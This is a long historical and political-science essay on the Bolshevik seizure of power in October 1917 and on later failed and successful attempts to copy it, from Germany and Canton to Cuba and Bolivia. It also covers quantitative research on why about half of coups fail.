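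The commanders planned to surround the whole district before closing in. While they slowly completed the ring, cadets, Cossacks and the women's battalion slipped into the palace. The attackers issued ultimatums and let the deadlines pass. Nobody had checked the fortress's guns in time, because the leaders expected not to need them. The ministers surrendered at about two on the morning of the 26th.

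The delay disrupted Lenin's plan to remove the government before the Congress of Soviets met. The Bolsheviks held up the opening until late evening, when they could wait no longer, and the delegates began their debate with the palace still under attack. Julius Martov, a left-wing Menshevik, proposed talks on a government of all the socialist parties, and the delegates agreed unanimously. Then most of the Mensheviks and the moderate Socialist Revolutionaries denounced the attack and walked out. The Left Socialist Revolutionaries stayed but at first refused to join a government, so Lenin formed one from Bolsheviks alone.

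The American historian Alexander Rabinowitch (2010) thinks Lenin insisted on violence before the congress to prevent a coalition. This fits what happened, but nobody has a document in which Lenin says so, and the walkout was his opponents' decision. If they had stayed, governing alone would have been much harder for him.

### Coup, disguised rising or defence?

The Harvard historian Richard Pipes gave the best-known account of October as a planned coup. He called it the "capture of governmental power by a small minority", as quoted in Time. Publishers Weekly's review of his *A Concise History of the Russian Revolution* says he saw a tightly organised conspiracy that gave the appearance of mass participation with almost none in fact. The events of the final night support his view, as small units took key points in the dark and the leaders hurried to present an elected congress with a completed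 seizure of power.

Trotsky agrees that the Bolsheviks planned the rising but interprets the quiet streets differently. He says the party could reduce the last stage to something like a conspiracy because it already had the workers and the garrison behind it. By 25 October, only "mate in two moves" remained. He says the talk of protecting the Soviet was a cover, since an attacker nearly always wants to look like a defender. Malaparte claimed that Trotsky had invented a technique that would work in any country, which Trotsky dismissed as an absurdity.

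Rabinowitch doubts that the defence was only a cover. He argues that Bolsheviks who knew the factories and barracks repeatedly overrode Lenin. After 10 October they looked into an immediate rising and concluded that they were not ready and that few people would join before the congress met. They then agreed to act only in ways they could justify as defending the soviets, and to let the congress replace the government. Radicals and moderates could both accept this, for different reasons. Mintzberg and Waters would probably call it a consensus strategy. Rabinowitch says an open attempt to overthrow the government began only after Lenin reached Smolny.

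These accounts conflict most over what the leaders intended on 24 October, and four documents bear on it:

- **The committee's press statement.** It denied that it was preparing to seize power. This is weak evidence, because plotters would have said the same.
- **The Central Committee's minutes for that morning.** The members discussed food, railway workers and a reserve headquarters, but not whether to remove the government before the congress. They had no audience to deceive, so this counts for more.
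- **Reports of a meeting with Bolshevik delegates that afternoon.** Stalin said the Central Committee had sided with those who wanted to gather strength before any rising. According to a letter that a participant wrote the next day, Trotsky said it would be a mistake to send even one armoured car to arrest the ministers, and that reopening the newspaper was "defence, comrades".
- **Lenin's letter of that evening.** Historians have often cited it as proof that he directed the rising, while others see a man in hiding trying to force a decision, according to the introduction to *Lenin Urges the Immediate Seizure of Power*.

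The sceptical reading of Lenin's letter is more convincing, because he would have had little reason to plead for an attack that his colleagues had already ordered. The letter and the minutes together make Rabinowitch's account the best of the three up to the evening of the 24th. Trotsky could reply that he would not have revealed his real plan to a large meeting, even of party members. Orders from before that evening assigning units to arrest the ministers would support him. The instruction to watch the government slightly supports him, though a committee worried only about defence might also have given it.

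Trotsky also wrote his account after party rivals had begun using the history of October against each other. In 1918 Stalin had praised him as the main organiser of the rising. When Trotsky (1924) used the events of 1917 against his rivals, Stalin (1924) responded by citing the minutes of 10 October. Soviet editors later added a note claiming that Trotsky had abstained in that day's vote. Rabinowitch counts twelve members present, with ten voting for and two against, so by his count nobody abstained.

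Pipes is right that few people took part on the last night, but he underrates their support. Of 667 soviets whose delegates stated a preference before the congress, 505 wanted to transfer all power to the soviets. That was a mandate for soviet government, and many of those who gave it expected several parties to share power.

### Would the September plan have worked?

Rabinowitch has often considered this question and always concludes that the party would have suffered a worse defeat than in July. Trotsky is less sure. He thinks that from the middle of September the Bolsheviks could hope to take and keep power, but that Lenin's plan would have put the party at great risk. At the first setback, it might have lost its new majority in the Soviet.

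The reports from October support Rabinowitch. Even a month after Lenin's letter, many workers and soldiers would not act for the party alone. In September Kerensky had not yet threatened to send the garrison away, and the Soviet had no committee to command it. Surrounding the theatre would also have meant attacking other socialists whom many soldiers still trusted. Lenin relied heavily on his party's new majorities, but votes did not reliably show who would fight. In Moscow 90 per cent of the garrison voted Bolshevik in September, yet organisers there still doubted in October that the troops would answer the party's call.

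Lenin misjudged Moscow from a distance, writing that victory there was certain and that there was nobody to fight. When the Moscow Bolsheviks rose after the news from Petrograd, they needed eight days of heavy fighting to win, although one of their leaders thought they outnumbered their opponents by ten to one.

The July Days are the closest thing to a test in Petrograd itself. In July the party's Military Organization had encouraged the soldiers, against the wishes of the Central Committee. Thousands of armed people took to the streets, but the party's leaders had not decided to take power, the Soviet opposed them, and troops at the front might have marched on the city. By October the Bolsheviks led the Soviet, and the front-line soldiers whom Kerensky summoned mostly refused to help him. The Military Organization had also learned from July, and its leaders asked Lenin for another ten to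 fifteen days to prepare.

Lenin's impatience was more useful in October than in September. His letters kept a divided leadership thinking about taking power. According to *October* in the London Review of Books, Orlando Figes argues that history would have gone differently if the guards had not let Lenin into Smolny without a pass. The congress would very probably have voted to replace Kerensky anyway, so Lenin's arrival may have had more effect on who governed next than on whether the government fell.

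### What had they decided, and when?

Lenin's aim was fixed by April, when he returned from exile calling for a socialist revolution. His party's aim was not, since Kamenev and others wanted a broad socialist coalition. Lenin proposed several routes, and his colleagues used none of them as he had written it:

| Step | In Lenin's September letter? | When leaders in Petrograd chose it |
|---|---|---|
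| Resist the garrison's transfer | No | From 9 October |
| Claim authority over its orders | No | By 21 October |
| Gain the Peter and Paul Fortress | Yes | About 23 October |
| Reopen the newspapers under guard | No | Morning of 24 October |
| Take the telegraph and telephone exchange | Yes | 24–25 October |
| Arrest the government | Yes | Apparently the night of 24–25 October |

Lenin had named three of the six steps well in advance, but not the two that gave the Bolsheviks the garrison and made the others easy. If the first irreversible act was the claim to control the garrison's orders, the leaders in Petrograd had settled only those two steps before it. They improvised the rest, partly in response to Kerensky, whose raid on the newspapers gave them a reason to call out troops. Trotsky himself concedes that the most important processes in those days took place in the factories and barracks,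 somehow "of their own accord".

The Bolsheviks had prepared for months by winning votes in the soviets and recruiting in the regiments. But they had not created their greatest advantages, which were an unpopular war, soldiers who refused to go to the front, and a government that had lost control of its capital. Rabinowitch found that they took office with no plan for governing and built their state over the following year in response to one emergency after another.

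## Can a successful revolution be turned into a method?

Trotsky dismissed Malaparte's idea that the technique of October 1917 would work in any country, yet in 1923 he had urged German Communists to set a date for their own insurrection. The Bolsheviks had founded the Communist International, or Comintern, in 1919 to spread their revolution, and its officials spent the next decade trying to turn the 1917 victory into a method. Fidel Castro's followers tried much the same after they won in Cuba in 1959. Both groups had money, veteran advisers and a success to copy, but most of their attempts failed.

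### The March Action, 1921

The Comintern's best hope was Germany, where the Communist Party (KPD) had more than 400,000 members by early 1921. In a letter to Lenin, the former party leader Paul Levi reported that an envoy from Moscow had told the party's leadership that Russia was in great difficulty and needed relief from the west. The envoy also said the party had 500,000 members and could count on 1.5 million workers, enough to overthrow the government. *German Revolution, xi*, by the left-communist group International Communist Current, quotes the letter.

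The party's leaders adopted this line on 17 March and called a general strike a week later, after police had moved into the industrial district around Halle. *Germany and Hungary*, a chapter of a book on the fate of the Russian Revolution, puts the number of strikers at about 200,000, less than half the party's membership and less than a seventh of the workers the envoy had counted on. Party leaders tried to escalate the conflict with sabotage and faked bomb attacks on Communist property, and in some places members fought workers who refused to stop work. The strike was over by the beginning of April. Party membership fell from 450,000 to about 180,000.

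The rising failed at the first stage, when most workers ignored the call. Its defenders believed in a "theory of the offensive", in which a minority could set the majority moving by attacking. This left out much of what had made October possible, since the Bolsheviks had won majorities in the soviets before they acted. The historian Broué recounts in *Germany 1921* that the Comintern turned away from such attempts at a congress that summer. It told its parties to win over most workers first, partly by cooperating with other socialists.

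### A German October, 1923

Two years later the Comintern had a better opportunity. French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, in January 1923. The currency collapsed, and in August a wave of strikes brought down the government. In a private memorandum of 7 August, Stalin wrote that Moscow should hold the German Communists back because they had none of the advantages the Bolsheviks had had in 1917: the demand for peace, land for the peasants, and the support of most workers and the peasantry. *The ‘German October’ of 1923* (Riddell, 2021) describes how Zinoviev, Radek and Trotsky pressed for action anyway.

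By the end of September they had planned for the KPD to join the left-wing Social Democratic government of Saxony and use its position to arm the workers. When the national government intervened, the party would call for Saxony's defence, and a national rising would follow. The plan reused one of the most effective ideas from Petrograd, where the Bolsheviks had presented each step as protecting the Soviet. Trotsky also wanted a fixed date. International Communist Current's *The German Revolution, Part XIII* says he proposed 7 November, the anniversary of the Petrograd rising, while other accounts give 9 November, the anniversary of Germany's own 1918 revolution. The KPD's chairman, Heinrich Brandler, refused to commit to a day and asked for Trotsky to come and help organise the rising, but the Russian leaders kept him at home.

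August Thalheimer, who led the party with Brandler, later criticised the plan. The Bolsheviks, he says, set a date a few days ahead, when they already had the soldiers on their side. The German plan was months old by the time it was due, and it assumed that Germany would go through the same changes between August and October as Russia had in 1917. In those weeks, according to Thalheimer's *A Missed Opportunity?*, the German government brought in wages that kept some of their value, began to stabilise the currency and, on 26 September, publicly called off resistance in the Ruhr. The Communists did not respond to these changes because they were saving their strength for the rising.

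Communists entered the Saxon government around 10 October. Moscow had instructed them to arm 50,000 to 60,000 workers and ignore General Müller, the army commander there. Müller banned the workers' militias and took control of the state police within a week. On 21 October Brandler asked a conference of workers' delegates in Chemnitz for a general strike against the army's advance. A Social Democratic minister threatened to walk out, and the delegates sent the proposal to a small committee. The KPD's leaders called off the rising.

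Thalheimer had a motive to argue that nobody could have won, because he and Brandler lost the leadership over the defeat. He says most of the delegates came from factories, but by his own count only 140 of more than 350 did. Trotsky thought the party had missed a real chance by reacting too late. He may be right about the summer, when nobody tried to seize power. For October, most of the evidence, including the events in Hamburg, supports Thalheimer.

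A party leader, Hermann Remmele, had left Saxony before the vote. He told the Hamburg Communists that risings were starting across the country, and he overruled their objections. Some historians suspect that local militants wanted to force the party to act, but Riddell treats the episode as a misunderstanding. Early on 23 October, between several hundred and 1,300 of the city's 14,000 party members seized more than a dozen police stations and built barricades, but residents of only one district, Barmbek, helped them. The fighters slipped away that night. About 100 people had died, most of them bystanders.

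Another difference, missing from Stalin's list, was that the German army, unlike the Petrograd garrison, was a small force of long-service volunteers with little reason to mutiny. The planners in Moscow had specified nearly every step weeks ahead, but only the entry into the Saxon government went as they intended.

### Canton and a manual

The rising in Canton (now Guangzhou) got further, but far more people died. In 1927 the Chinese nationalists turned on their Communist allies and killed thousands of them. Stalin wanted a success in China, and the Comintern sent Heinz Neumann, a young German who had taken part in the Hamburg rising. On 11 December, a regiment of army cadets and a few thousand armed workers took most of the city within hours and proclaimed a soviet government. The general strike they had counted on did not spread. After the first day Ye Ting, the officer in charge, who had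 arrived just before the rising, wanted to withdraw to the countryside, but Neumann insisted on attacking. Nationalist troops retook the city by 13 December, and more than 5,000 people died, most of them in the reprisals.

In 1928 the Comintern published a manual, *Armed Insurrection*, under the invented name A. Neuberg. Soviet officers and German veterans wrote much of it. The manual discusses the political conditions for a rising and gives long practical advice on weapons, street fighting and work inside the enemy's army. Its case studies are risings in Hamburg, Canton, Tallinn and Shanghai. About 300 Communists began the Tallinn rising in 1924 and were defeated in a morning. Only the last of the three Shanghai risings succeeded, and nationalists massacred the city's Communists three weeks later. The next Communist parties to take power by their own efforts, in Yugoslavia, Albania and China,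 did it with armies raised mostly in the countryside.

### How Castro's plan failed

Castro's victory owed more to replanning than his followers later suggested. In late 1956 he sailed from Mexico with 81 men to overthrow Fulgencio Batista, who had seized power in 1952. Frank País, who ran the underground in the city of Santiago, was to start an uprising as they landed. País acted on 30 November, but the boat did not reach Cuba until two days later, when it ran aground. On 5 December the army surprised the expedition at Alegría de Pío. According to legend, 12 men survived to fight on, though other counts are around 20.

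The survivors hid in the Sierra Maestra mountains, where they depended on País for supplies and recruits. Castro still expected a general strike to bring Batista down, but the one his movement called in April 1958 failed badly. That summer Batista sent some 10,000 soldiers into the mountains after about 300 guerrillas. Many of the soldiers did not want to fight, and the offensive collapsed. Castro then sent columns west, and Batista fled on 1 January 1959.

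Castro kept the same aim throughout, but the long rural war was his fallback plan. The urban underground raised money, sent weapons and diverted Batista's police, and many of its members died. Castro admitted in 1968 that the fighters in the mountains had received nearly all the admiration, and that this played down the underground's role.

### How the theory lost its conditions

Ernesto "Che" Guevara, an Argentine doctor who had become one of Castro's commanders, turned the campaign into a general theory. In *Guerrilla Warfare* (1960), he argued that irregular forces could beat an army and should fight mainly in the countryside. He also argued that they need not wait for every condition for revolution to exist, because a small armed band could create some of those conditions. This band was the *foco*, the centre from which revolt would spread.

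However, Guevara wrote that a guerrilla war could not start against a government that had come to power by some kind of popular vote, fraudulent or not, and kept up at least an appearance of legality. People would not take up arms while peaceful methods still seemed possible.

In *An Historical Critique of the Emergence and Evolution of Ernesto Che Guevara's Foco Theory* (1995), the historian Matt Childs compared some two dozen articles, speeches, interviews and books on the theory by Guevara, Castro and the French philosopher Régis Debray. He found that the theory kept changing with the needs of Cuban politics. In 1962 most other governments in the Americas joined in isolating Cuba, and Castro declared that a revolutionary's duty was to make the revolution. In a 1963 essay, Guevara no longer exempted elected governments from armed struggle, and he now tended to treat them as a front for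 the rich. In December 1964 he told an American interviewer that armed struggle would open the way in nearly all of Latin America.

Debray went furthest in *Revolution in the Revolution?* (1967). He warned guerrillas against depending on the cities and argued that the armed band should lead the political party, or even become it. This version suited Castro, who had quarrelled with Cuba's old Communists, but it poorly described how he had survived in 1957.

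In the terms of Bratman and colleagues' plan library, Guevara and Debray kept the recipe for revolution but gradually removed the conditions for using it. This made the method easier to apply in any country, but much less likely to show when a revolution should not be attempted.

### Bolivia, 1966–67

Guevara had seen the method fail before he took it to Bolivia. A group he had sponsored in Argentina collapsed in 1964, and his own expedition to the Congo failed the next year. ARSOF History's *Today a New Stage Begins*, from the US Army's special operations historians, describes how he considered Peru and Argentina before choosing Bolivia. Two Bolivian Communists, the brothers Inti and Coco Peredo, had told him that President René Barrientos faced widespread opposition. They did not mention that Barrientos had just won an election with more than 60 per cent of the vote. Under the rule he set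 out in 1960, Guevara should have avoided Bolivia.

Guevara's plan for Bolivia had many stages. The guerrillas would set up a base, train, and harass the army until it scattered its troops to protect towns. They would then isolate three cities and cut the railway to Argentina and an oil pipeline. The United States would send advisers and later its own troops, who would exhaust themselves in a second Vietnam. Meanwhile, the Bolivian base would support risings in neighbouring countries, starting with Peru at the end of 1967.

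The Peredos bought a 3,000-acre farm in Bolivia's rugged, thinly populated south-east, and Guevara arrived in November 1966. Mario Monje, the head of the Bolivian Communist Party, had promised 20 men. On 31 December he came to the camp and demanded to lead the war. Guevara refused, and the party withdrew its support. Guevara's men had been studying Quechua, but many people in the area spoke Guaraní.

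In March 1967 deserters talked, the army found the farm, and the fighting began months too early. The guerrillas, about 50 of them, won their first ambushes. In April they split into two groups that never found each other again, and the army captured Debray, who had been visiting. Guevara's diary records month after month that no peasants were joining. On 31 August soldiers destroyed the group separated from Guevara. On 8 October a new battalion of Bolivian Rangers captured Guevara in a ravine, and a soldier shot him the next day on orders from La Paz.

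| | Cuba, 1956–58 | Bolivia, 1966–67 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler | Took power in a coup and stopped an election | Joined a coup in 1964, then won an election |
| Peasants | Squatters in the mountains faced eviction | Many had received land after 1953 |
| Cities | An underground sent recruits, money and arms | The Communist Party withdrew its help |
| Leader | A famous Cuban | An Argentine in disguise, with Cuban officers |
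| United States | Stopped arms shipments in March 1958 | Trained the Rangers who caught Guevara |

*From Cuba to Bolivia*, a study of the theory in practice, likewise concludes that the economic, social and nationalist forces that had helped Castro were missing in Bolivia. Bolivia did have the most memorable parts of the Cuban story: rough terrain, a remote farm, a small band of committed fighters and a weak army.

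### Why people copy the visible part

The political scientist Kurt Weyland thinks people often make the mistake of treating a successful revolution as a method they can repeat. In *Making Waves*, he blames two mental shortcuts that people use when information is uncertain. Under the availability heuristic, they give too much weight to a vivid recent event. Under the representativeness heuristic, they judge by similarity and draw firm conclusions from very few cases, often only one. People who have just watched a king fall in a neighboring country will therefore overrate their chance of bringing down their own.

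His clearest example is 1848. The French king fell on 24 February. Protests reached Baden on 27 February, Vienna on 13 March and Berlin on 18 March, and within a month half of Europe was in revolt. Very few of these revolts achieved lasting reform, because other rulers kept control of their armies. After 1917 imitation spread more slowly but was more successful. By then, workers had parties and unions whose leaders were better informed than the workers themselves, and those leaders held back until defeat in the First World War had weakened the German and Austrian governments.

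Three waves of revolt are a small basis for a general law, and the Comintern does not fit it well, since its leaders were experienced and well informed but still wrong. Weyland (2019) answers in *A Theory of Reactionary Waves* that parties with open internal debate correct such errors, whereas close-knit organisations that demand uniformity make them worse. Events in 1923 partly support his argument. Brandler objected in Moscow that Saxony's workers were not ready for Communists to enter the government, and according to Thalheimer the Russians appealed to his discipline.

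Bochsler, Freyburg and Ruth-Lovell argue against Weyland in *The Surprising Rationality behind the Diffusion of Mass Uprisings* that an uprising abroad can be real evidence about a government at home. If one government falls, similar governments nearby may be weaker than they looked, which fits Kuran's point that people hide their discontent. Their model implies that neighbouring regimes should fall, make concessions or step up repression more often during a wave of protest. Many rulers did make concessions at once in March 1848, so the crowds were not simply deluded.

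Bochsler and colleagues' argument fits Cuba less well. People who learned rationally from Castro would have started guerrilla wars mainly against dictators like Batista, and would have become more cautious as other attempts failed. Instead, guerrillas fought elected governments in Venezuela, Colombia and Peru, and Guevara went to Bolivia after two defeats.

Self-interest may explain some of this as well as mental shortcuts do. Moscow's envoy in 1921 wanted a German uprising because Russia needed help. Cuba was isolated and needed allies. If a copy failed, most of the dead would be Germans, Chinese or Bolivians, so the people recommending it could be optimistic at little risk to themselves. Guevara was an exception, since he risked his own life on the theory.

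### The other side learns too

Batista and Kerensky had never seen the methods used to defeat them, but later governments had. The more famous a victory became, the better those governments knew what to expect. In Peru, Manco had likewise learned from Atahualpa's capture.

Rulers can also learn better than rebels. Weyland, in *Crafting Counterrevolution*, finds that Europe's conservatives panicked in the spring of 1848 because they, too, thought what happened in Paris could happen anywhere. They later recovered, debated their options, and took back control one country at a time. They could wait for a good moment, while the crowds had to act before their enthusiasm faded.

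Latin American governments overrated the Cuban example as much as the guerrillas did, so they hit back hard. Weyland (2019), in *Diffusion Effects of the Cuban Revolution*, says they defeated all the ill-planned guerrilla movements that the revolution inspired. "Defeated" is too strong for Colombia, where a group founded on the Cuban model in 1964 was still fighting in the 2020s, but none of the movements took power in the 1960s. Governments also tried to remove the grievances behind the revolts through social reforms, which the United States funded through the Alliance for Progress. Weyland thinks that reasonably effective reforms helped Venezuela and Colombia remain democracies.

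In Bolivia, Guevara counted on a large American intervention to turn the population against the government, but the United States sent a training team of fewer than 20 soldiers.

### Doctrines that people rewrote

Mao Zedong succeeded after abandoning the Comintern's approach. In September 1927 the Chinese party ordered him to lead a rising aimed at the city of Changsha. When it failed, he took about 1,000 survivors into the mountains. A year later he wrote an essay on why a small Communist area could survive there. He argued that this required fighting among rival warlords, a recent mass movement in the area, and a regular Communist army. Mao began with conditions, unlike Guevara, who removed them from his theory over time.

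Mao's colleagues kept trying the older method. In 1930 the party's forces took Changsha and held it for little more than a week. In 1934 they lost their main base while following the advice of a German Comintern agent, and began the retreat known as the Long March. Mao complained in 1936 about comrades who copied Soviet military manuals without asking whether they suited China. In 1938 he described a long war in three stages: defence, stalemate and counter-offensive.

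The Vietnamese Communists borrowed these stages and changed them when they didn't work. Ho Chi Minh had contributed a chapter on the peasants to the Comintern's manual, so he knew both doctrines. In early 1951 his general Vo Nguyen Giap moved on to open attacks on French positions near Hanoi and lost thousands of men. At Dien Bien Phu in January 1954, Giap cancelled a quick assault that his Chinese advisers had favoured and spent nearly seven more weeks preparing. In 1968 the Communists attacked cities across South Vietnam and expected the population to rise up, but it didn't. They finally won with a conventional army. They had planned to take two years, 1975 and 1976, but when the South's army began to collapse in March 1975, they sped up and took Saigon on 30 April.

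In Nicaragua the Sandinistas began by closely imitating the Cubans, and the army broke up their rural bands in 1963 and 1967. The movement later split over strategy. The faction that came to dominate allied itself with businessmen and clergy against the dictator, Anastasio Somoza, and supported uprisings in the towns. Humberto Ortega, one of its leaders, said afterwards that the Sandinistas had expected the people to support the guerrillas but found that the guerrillas had to support the people. A general strike and an offensive in June 1979 drove Somoza out in July. This strategy was much closer to what Castro had done than to what Guevara and Debray had written.

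The three cases are weak evidence that a doctrine can work in another country if people rewrite it for local conditions. All three are victories, and it is easy to call a change "adaptation" once it has worked. Communists in Malaya also drew on Mao, and the British defeated them in a war that lasted from 1948 to 1960. Mao himself had help that no doctrine could supply. Japan's invasion wrecked the nationalist government's best armies, and he later told Japanese visitors that it had helped his party to power. Rewriting a doctrine probably matters most because it makes people check whether the method suits their country. That may save them from the worst attempts, even if it does not produce a victory.

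The Sandinistas' success soon inspired imitators. In January 1981 guerrillas in neighbouring El Salvador launched what they called a final offensive and appealed for a general uprising. Few people joined, and within days the United States, with Somoza's fall still recent, resumed military aid to the government. The war lasted eleven more years and ended in a negotiated peace.

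## Do coups succeed through preparation?

Coups are the best available check on whether preparation helps a seizure of power succeed, because scholars have listed hundreds of them, including many that failed. No comparable list exists for conquests, and revolutions are too rare and too different from one another for averages to mean much.

### Counting the failures

Excluding 281 conspiracies, the Cline Center's registry lists 880 cases, and plotters took power in 472 of them, or 54 per cent. Counting the conspiracies as failures lowers the rate to 472 of 1,161, or 41 per cent. Even that is probably too high, because many plots must have dissolved undetected. If there were one such plot for every conspiracy in the registry, the rate would be about 33 per cent.

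Powell and Thyne, who exclude plots, found 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded. Using a later version of their data, *coups and regimes* reports 491 attempts since 1950, about half of which succeeded.

The gap between 50 and 54 per cent may come partly from different definitions. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) quotes the Cline Center's definition, which includes efforts to displace the leaders of any branch of government and so would cover a president who shuts down parliament. Powell and Thyne count only attempts to unseat the chief executive, and they excluded 52 power grabs by leaders already in office, who presumably succeed more often than outsiders do.

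The seven-day rule counts a junta that falls on the eighth day as a success, the same as one that rules for decades. Captain Sanogo's 2012 coup in Mali therefore counts as a success, although he handed the presidency to a civilian about three weeks later under pressure from neighbouring countries.

Success rates differ surprisingly little between regions, from 46 per cent in the Middle East to 56 per cent in Asia, excluding Europe, which had only 12 attempts. They have varied more over time, and 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded. But while attempts have become much rarer since the 1960s, the share that succeed has shown no lasting change. Two recent theories try to explain why about half of all coups fail, and they differ on how much preparation could matter.

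### Making it look finished

For *Seizing Power*, Singh compiled 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He describes a coup as a coordination game, as an alternative to Luttwak's view of it as a battle and to the view that it is a kind of election among officers.

Singh uses a standard game theory model called the battle of the sexes, in which two players want different outcomes but would both rather agree than clash. Suppose a colonel prefers the government to the plotters. Using invented numbers, he values the outcome at 2 if he and his fellow officers all back the government, 1 if they all back the plotters, and 0 if he and the others take opposite sides. If q is the chance that the others will join the coup, joining is worth q to him and staying loyal is worth 2(1 − q). He should join if q is above two-thirds, even though he would have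 preferred the coup never to happen.

Plotters therefore need to raise q, which they can do without changing anyone's politics. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017), a review of Singh's book, identifies the advice on what plotters should broadcast after seizing the radio station as the most original part of Singh's argument. Singh argues that instead of spending time on their grievances, they should announce that they have already won and that the important commanders have pledged support. Even if the announcement is false when they make it, it may become true within an hour.

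Singh's interviews with Ghanaian officers are fairly good evidence that officers in a coup join the side they expect to win. Most said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They looked for the likely winner, partly out of self-interest and partly because they did not want their soldiers to die for a lost cause. This would also explain why most coups involve little bloodshed.

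Singh separates coups led by the high command, by middle-ranking officers and by the lower ranks, and finds that the chance of success rises with the leader's rank. A general can telephone other commanders, call meetings and issue orders that look normal, while a sergeant has to start shooting to get attention. Under this report's four questions, rank counts as an existing advantage, and a general with a mediocre plan may well do better than a sergeant with a good one.

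Rank does not guarantee success, however. In August 1991 the Soviet high command backed the removal of Gorbachev, and the plotters had far more force than their opponent, Russian president Boris Yeltsin. Yeltsin's side spread the word that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting. The plotters came to doubt that their own troops would obey and called off the attack on the parliament building.

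Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and that by starting in 1950 Singh leaves out the many coups in Europe, China and Japan between the world wars. Orbach also thinks Singh dismisses ideology too quickly. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied part of the city centre, and some undecided generals were leaning towards them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the rising. Since the rebels themselves regarded him as divine, hardly anyone could go on supporting them.

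The July 2016 coup attempt in Turkey is a harder case for Singh. The plotters seized a major television station and announced that they had taken over, much as he would advise. But President Erdoğan was still free and spoke to the nation through an aide's iPhone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. A defender of Singh could reasonably reply that Erdoğan's appearance showed officers that the matter was not settled, which the theory says will make a coup fail. But the same could be said of any failed coup. The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz raises a similar problem in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. Singh credits the plotters in Ghana in 1967 with nearly winning through their control of information, yet loyal middle-ranking officers arrested them.

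To test the theory properly, researchers would need to know what officers expected before they chose sides. Interviews years later are a poor substitute, because an officer who joined the winners out of conviction and one who joined out of caution can both say they expected that side to win.

If Singh is broadly right, plotters need a plan, but it can be short. It has to cover the broadcast, its text and a few visible seizures to make the text believable. Carvalho's order for Lisbon in 1974 covered all of these and much more.

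### Plotters choose when to move

In *When Coups Win*, the economist Francesco Capozza (2026) examines the decision to start a coup and argues that the success rate of coups reflects the risks plotters are willing to take, and is not evidence of how strong their governments are.

The reasoning is simple. Let V be the value of the prize to the plotters, C the cost of failure, and p the chance of success. Acting is worthwhile if pV is at least (1 − p)C, which gives a minimum chance of:

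p = C/(V + C)

Plotters should act once their chance of success reaches one-half if the prize and the penalty are equally large, one-quarter if the prize is worth three times the penalty, and three-quarters if the penalty is three times the prize. Baker and colleagues derive the same condition in a separate model, where it describes an officer or citizen who is equally inclined to join or stay out.

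Capozza's argument explains why the success rate could stay near one-half while coups became rarer. When governments get stronger, good opportunities come less often, so plotters wait longer and some never act. Those who do act have about the same odds of success as before.

But the rule gives a minimum, and the actual success rate should match it only if plotters act as soon as their chances reach that level, as Capozza assumes they do. A president's sudden flight might raise the odds from 10 to 90 per cent in an evening, and whoever then moves to take the palace has a 90 per cent chance of success. Plotters also misjudge their chances. And since nobody can measure V or C directly, a success rate of one-half implies that the two are equal only if the model is true. A better test would be to look for countries that suddenly began executing failed plotters. Attempts there should become rarer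 and succeed more often.

If Capozza is even partly right, success rates are a bad way to find out whether preparation works. One group of officers might spend six months winning over commanders, which raises its chances from 20 to 50 per cent. Another might do nothing until the president falls ill, which also raises its chances to 50 per cent. If both then act, half of such attempts will succeed. A researcher comparing the two groups would conclude that preparation made no difference, although the first group would never have had a good enough chance to act without it. Preparation might affect how many coups take place much more than how many succeed.

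The same reasoning could also explain Singh's finding about rank. A general has a good salary, a driver and a pension to lose, so he may wait for better odds than a sergeant would. Singh's explanation and Capozza's could both be true, and the success rates alone aren't enough to distinguish between them.

Capozza's model also assumes that an officer's influence on the result comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, so adding people to a crowd has no effect. The winners purge the losers, which gives undecided officers a reason to join early. A reputation for brutality therefore helps plotters, until other officers fear the new junta too much to want it in power. This part of the model is harder to check, and it fits poorly with the case of Turkey, where crowds seem to have mattered.

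### What each recruit costs

Preparing a coup usually means talking to people, and any of them may talk to the police. Suppose each person the plotters approach has a 3 per cent chance of informing on them, and that each decides independently. The chance that the secret survives n approaches is 0.97ⁿ:

| People approached | Chance that nobody informs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 54% |
| 50 | 22% |
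| 100 | 5% |

By the 23rd approach, the plot is more likely than not to have leaked. The 3 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. At 1 per cent, the plot would have about a 61 per cent chance of staying secret through 50 approaches. Real plotters also start with their closest friends, so the risk probably rises with each new person they approach.

Recruiting more people makes a coup more likely to succeed once it begins, but it can lower the plotters' overall chance of success because they are more likely to be betrayed and arrested before they act. Suppose that plotters who have approached 10 people succeed 30 per cent of the time once they move, and that those who have approached 50 succeed 80 per cent of the time. The small group has a 0.74 chance of avoiding betrayal, so its overall chance of success is 0.74 × 0.30, or 22 per cent. The large group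 has only a 0.22 chance of avoiding betrayal, so its overall chance is 0.22 × 0.80, or about 17 per cent.

A researcher whose list left out failed conspiracies would reach the opposite conclusion, that preparation helps a great deal, because small groups on the list would win 30 per cent of the time and large groups 80 per cent. The 281 conspiracies in the Cline Center's registry are therefore valuable, even though the record is incomplete.

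Plotters can reduce the risk of preparing a coup in several ways. They can recruit a few commanders and leave the rest to follow orders, or rely on a broadcast to win over officers they never approached. A group with an innocent reason to meet can sound people out more safely, as the Portuguese officers could while complaining about promotions. Plotters can also skip the conspiracy and act when soldiers are already angry.

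### Mutinies that became coups

A mutiny is a collective revolt by soldiers who want something other than political power, such as back pay or better equipment. A mutiny that turns into a coup is about as close as history comes to an experiment in seizing power without a plan. Schiel, Powell and Faulkner, in *Mutiny in Africa, 1950-2018*, identified 159 mutinies by active-duty troops and judged that eight of them, or 5 per cent, grew into coups or coup attempts. Five of those eight took power:

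| Mutiny | Early grievance | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Republic of Congo, 1966 | Demotion of a popular officer, Marien Ngouabi | Failed. Cuban troops protected the government, which made concessions |
| Burkina Faso, 1983 | Arrest of Captain Thomas Sankara | Succeeded. Commandos marched on the capital and put Sankara in power |
| Sierra Leone, 1992 | Conditions at the front | Succeeded. The president fled, and Captain Valentine Strasser replaced him |
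| Guinea, 1996 | Pay | Failed. Soldiers captured President Lansana Conté, who made promises and stayed in office |
| Côte d'Ivoire, 1999 | Unpaid bonuses for peacekeeping | Succeeded. General Robert Guéï took over |
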